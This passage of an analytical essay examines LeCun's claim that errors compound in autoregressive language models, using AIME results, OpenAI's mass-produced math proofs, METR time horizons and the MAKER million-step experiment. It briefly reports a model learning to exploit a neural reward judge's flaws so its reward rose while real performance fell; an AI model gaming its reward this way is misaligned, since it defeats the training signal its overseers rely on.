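Every extra token lowers the chance of success in LeCun's formula, so it has no sweet spot for length. The decline in accuracy beyond the sweet spot is closer to what LeCun predicts, but compounding errors are only one possible cause. R1 writes more on harder problems, and a chain of thought may also be long because the model is stuck. Random sampling, which LeCun compared to diffusion, does not seem to be the cause. Guo and colleagues found that reasoning models repeated themselves more when they always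 chose the most probable token, so the researchers kept some randomness in their tests.

### Long proofs

The AIME is graded only on final numbers, so a model can get credit for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. A mathematical proof is a harder test, since one false step can invalidate it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts include full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

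OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A single sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This is the kind of failure LeCun has in mind. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that were repaired, so an error in a finished proof can sometimes be corrected.

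About 45% of the papers, but none of the three withdrawn ones, came with code for the proof checker Lean. The code does not always cover a paper's main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper.

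*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens. If an agent wrote a million tokens as a single text, and each token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a fatal error, LeCun's formula would give it a 0.005% chance of success. At that rate, one attempt at each of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried would produce 0.2 successes on average. Either fatal errors are much rarer than that, or the agents did not depend on one unbroken text.

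The release does not show that long outputs are reliable. The model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted, and the published papers are a selection. Open problems are hard for reasons unrelated to length, so the lack of publishable progress on the other 91% can't be attributed to compounding errors.

A month earlier, OpenAI had used a very different set-up to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal "system". That system used 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found the proof in 88 hours and that translating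 it into Lean and verifying it took another 17.

Checking a text in pieces can greatly reduce the number of tokens needed to get it right, even if the model itself never recovers from an error. If e is 1%, a model that writes a whole 1,000-token text, has it checked and starts again after each failure needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million tokens. If a perfect checker instead inspects every 100 tokens, the model rewrites only the latest piece. Each piece has a 37% chance of being right and takes 2.7 attempts on average, so all ten take about 2,700 tokens. The number of tokens then grows in proportion to the text's length instead of exponentially. Few tasks have a perfect checker for every intermediate step, but Lean comes close for formal proofs.

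### Whether reasoning models are still autoregressive

LeCun's argument is about autoregressive models, so its defenders can question whether the systems behind these successes are such models. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation between LeCun and Manyika in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun says that a pure language model does no search. He says some systems do reason by search, with a language model producing many candidate sequences and a separate network rating them and picking the best. He calls these systems "no longer pure LLMs" but doesn't name any.

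The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, had attacked a similar claim in early 2025. He said critics of language models were calling o1 and R1 "not just LLMs" to look less wrong. R1, he wrote, is a "pure decoder only autoregressive model", which predicts the next token like its predecessors and has no separate component for reasoning. He left o1 aside because OpenAI keeps its design private, though he thought it was very likely the same.

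Sanfilippo is right about R1 when the model answers a question once. It writes a single text, token by token, and no second network chooses among candidates. R1-Zero's 77.9% on the AIME is an average over such answers. When the researchers took a majority vote over several answers, the score rose to 86.7%. With voting, the system generates and selects, although counting votes requires no second network. LeCun's description better fits the Navier–Stokes effort, which used thousands of agents and formal checking. The October manuscripts are harder to classify because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and a single agent may still write and compare several drafts.

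R1's search arguably happened during training, when a program scored 16 solutions at a time. That program is not used when R1 answers a user. DeepSeek changed the training but kept the autoregressive design, without the major redesign LeCun had called for. R1 is not a "pure LLM" if that means a model trained only to imitate text, but LeCun's formula does not depend on how a model was trained.

Sanfilippo goes further and says those who called language models a dead end were "just wrong". R1 cannot settle whether they were, because its training method needs a reliable way to score answers, which Guo and colleagues say is hard to construct for tasks like writing. When they used another neural network to judge helpfulness, the model learned to exploit the judge's flaws, and its reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. They limited training with this kind of judge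 to R1's last 400 updates.

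## Long tasks, forecasts and LeCun's later position, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task, such as repairing a program, by taking many steps in a row. LeCun's formula applies to agents if n is the number of steps in a task, instead of the number of tokens in an answer, and e is the chance that a step ruins the task. In 2025 the formula turned out to fit a large set of results on agents quite well.

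### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person. For each agent, it fitted a curve of success rate against human completion time and used the curve to estimate the agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

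The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a much simpler curve fits about as well. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, which is its 50% horizon T50:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T50)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. A half-life of 59 minutes corresponds to an error probability e of about 1.2% per minute. By the same formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

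The horizon at any other success rate p is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of T50, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives 19 minutes at 80% and 51 seconds at 99%. METR's estimate at 80% was 15 minutes.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better, completing about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that take twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error that understates the contrast.) He suggested that people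 may be better at repairing failed subtasks, but also that the human curve mixes people of different ability.

### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord gave up the constant rate within a year. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

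If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of 0.37.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two curves give:

| Success rate | Task length if k = 1 | Task length if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
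| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 7.4 hours |

A falling failure rate thus makes success more likely on very long tasks but shortens the tasks a model can complete with 99% reliability. Nobody has measured this length, called the 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could skew the result. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon about twenty times higher, which led Ord to call such horizons "deeply uncertain".

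A failure rate that falls during a task would count against LeCun, since e would shrink as the work goes on. But METR's curve can't show such a fall, because each task in the set has one length, and a curve drawn across tasks mixes changes during a task with differences between tasks. As with questions of mixed difficulty, averaging alone can make the rate appear to fall. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) simulated tasks with constant but different failure rates, fitted a single Weibull curve to all of them, and got a k of 0.53. Zhao also proved that METR's type of curve is always compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

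Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the failure rate changes. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability exp(−Z·t^k), where t is the task's length and Z its difficulty. Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z·t^k), which is also the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the failure rate is constant, k is 1 and this factor is 2. A factor below 2 means the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

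In METR's data the factor tends to be smaller. For the stronger models, Zhao's median estimates correspond to a factor of about 1.3 in the older set of tasks and 1.4 in the newer one. No model in the main analyses showed a statistically clear fall in the failure rate. The five strongest models in the older set all showed a rise, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. The evidence from the newer set is less clear, because the effect is no longer statistically significant for any of the ten strongest models when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times.

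Compounding errors would produce a rising rate, which also agrees with what Sinha and colleagues found when they had models keep a running total. But Zhao cautions that this reading assumes a 60-minute task behaves like the first 60 minutes of a longer one, which METR's data can't test. Otherwise, the result may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time humans need. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI is only loosely linked to that time. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

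How often repeated runs of the same task agree is also relevant to LeCun's picture of a random walk away from the truth. METR reports that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, six runs would all agree on only about 3% of tasks. Whether GPT-5 fails therefore depends much more on the task than on chance during the run.

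### The same algebra, opposite forecasts

In the half-life model, the task length an agent completes half the time is 0.69/e. If e stays fixed, that length is a ceiling. If e halves every d months, the length doubles every d months:

length after m months = starting length × 2^(m/d)

Ord pointed out that if the failure rate halved every seven months, that would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had both doubled about every seven months. LeCun claimed only that training cannot bring e to zero, not that e is fixed. To conclude that there is a low ceiling, he must also assume that e will soon stop falling. The formula doesn't support that assumption, or the optimist's assumption that e will keep halving.

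So far e has kept falling, and faster than before. In March 2026, Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, already felt much too conservative to her. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

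Going from 59 minutes to 40 hours takes a little over five doublings, or about 37 months at the old pace and 19 at the new one. In Ord's terms, e has dropped from 1.2% per minute to about 0.03%.

The newest horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest, and from May it warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

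In the half-life model, the 99% horizon reaches a given length 43 months after the 50% horizon if horizons double every seven months, and 22 months after it if they double every 3.6 months. With a k of 0.6, the delays are about 71 and 37 months. Two forecasters who accept the same trend could therefore disagree by years about when agents will be reliable enough, if one needs near-perfect agents and the other can tolerate failures.

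Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by a newer one, and found that the newer agent was markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. Some of the fall in e may therefore come from agents recovering from mistakes, a possibility that LeCun's formula leaves out.

### A million steps without an error

Developers can also lower e from outside the model. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). At an error rate of 0.2% per move, the chance of getting every move right in one pass is about 1 in 10^900.

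Their system, MAKER, never lets one model write the whole solution. Each call to a model gets the current position and produces a single move. The system asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of any other, with k set to 3. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree with each other (the worst case), then

P(a move is right) = p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k)

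At p = 99.8%, the vote picks a wrong move about 8 times in a billion, and the chance of a perfect million-move solution is about 99%. Raising k from 3 to 4 makes wrong moves 500 times rarer and adds about one extra call per move. The probability of success still shrinks exponentially with the number of moves, as in LeCun's formula, but each step can be made much more reliable with little extra computation.

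MAKER completed the puzzle with no errors. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that the errors were not fully independent. If a model tends to repeat the same mistake, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The system therefore discards answers with warning signs, such as excessive length, before counting votes.

The method needs small steps whose answers a program can compare. Two calls that choose the same move give identical output, but two good paragraphs rarely match word for word. Each call must also be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If each call had to produce 500 moves instead of one, it would be right only 37% of the time. Someone also has to know how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues gave the models the rule for solving the puzzle, so the experiment tested execution, not planning.

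Most long tasks are not like this. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, so nobody can list the steps in advance. Still, the experiment refutes the idea that a system built from token-by-token models cannot complete a million dependent steps.

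### LeCun's forecast and the debate over timelines

In March 2023 LeCun predicted that nobody "in their right mind" would use autoregressive models within five years, that is, by March 2028. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody would use such language models as the central component of an AI system. The second prediction has a deadline nearly two years later and is easier to satisfy, because language models could still be used as one part of a larger system.

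In December 2026, fifteen months before its deadline, the original forecast looks likely to fail. Language models still lead the field, and LeCun is still urging researchers to stop working on them. The 2025 version is harder to judge because people could reasonably disagree about which component is central in a system like MAKER, or in one that has a proof checker test every result.

LeCun also connected the weakness of language models to timelines, telling Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. By contrast, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued that the growth of time horizons, by then about tenfold a year, suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, though it forecast that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

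The best evidence for the sceptics now comes from ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

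These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that apply METR's horizons to all work, but they do not show that compounding errors caused the failures. An agent can fail at a 20-minute office task because it lacks context or misjudges what its employer wants, and either problem can arise in the first minute. To attribute the failures to compounding, researchers would need to vary the length of the same task and see where the runs go wrong.

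Even if someone proved that autoregressive models cannot reach human level, we could infer little about when human-level AI will arrive, because that would depend on how soon someone builds a better design. LeCun expected systems of the kind he proposes within a few years. Someone who accepts both his criticism and his optimism about the alternative could expect human-level AI fairly soon.

The argument offers little reassurance about the dangers of language models, because an unreliable agent can still do harm if it can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

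### LeCun's case in 2025 and 2026

On a slide from September 2025, LeCun added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the formula. The caveat matches what he had told Fridman, but it does not address the disputed premises, because the argument does not need independence.

The slides for LeCun's lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), do not include the formula. By then he was presenting the work of AMI Labs, a company that builds the kind of system he recommends. On the opening slide, he asks why AI can "write code, pass the bar exam and win IMO" (the International Mathematical Olympiad) but cannot clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. LeCun here takes for granted that AI can produce long chains of correct reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with his 2024 slide.

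LeCun's case now rests partly on data. A language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 million bytes per second through the optic nerves, or 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. He concludes that text alone cannot lead to human-level AI. The comparison measures bytes rather than information, and much of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier. This argument is separate from his argument that errors compound with length, and would apply even to a language model that never made an error.

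The rest of LeCun's case is about planning. He says agents based on language models map a situation directly to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". He still proposes a world model to supply that ability.

LeCun left the formula out of one lecture, but he may well still believe the argument. The lecture was about robots and sensors, so a slide on tokens would have been of little relevance. Although his emphasis has shifted, he still tells researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on language models at all.

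His alternative faces a version of the same problem. For plans of several steps, one slide has the world model "applied auto-regressively in representation space". The model predicts the state of the world after the first action, then uses that prediction as the input for the second. Suppose each prediction adds an error of size δ and multiplies the error it inherits by a. After n steps the total is

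δ × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1))

If a is below 1, old errors fade and the total error never exceeds δ/(1−a), but if a is above 1, the total grows exponentially. With δ at 1% of the scale that matters, the error after 50 steps is below 10% of that scale if a is 0.9 and more than ten times that scale if a is 1.1.

This happens in practice. The slides show robots planning with V-JEPA 2, a world model that Assran, LeCun and colleagues described in 2025. They acknowledge that errors accumulate in autoregressive prediction and make it harder to plan far ahead. They train the model partly on its own predictions to limit this, and the robot carries out only the first action of each plan before looking again and making a new one.

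LeCun also proposes a hierarchy of models, in which the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. Planning a trip from New York to Paris then takes a few large predictions instead of millions of small ones, so n is smaller. Both remedies are sensible, but neither is unique to world models. A coding agent can also check its work against the world by running tests after each change, and it can write an outline before filling in the details.
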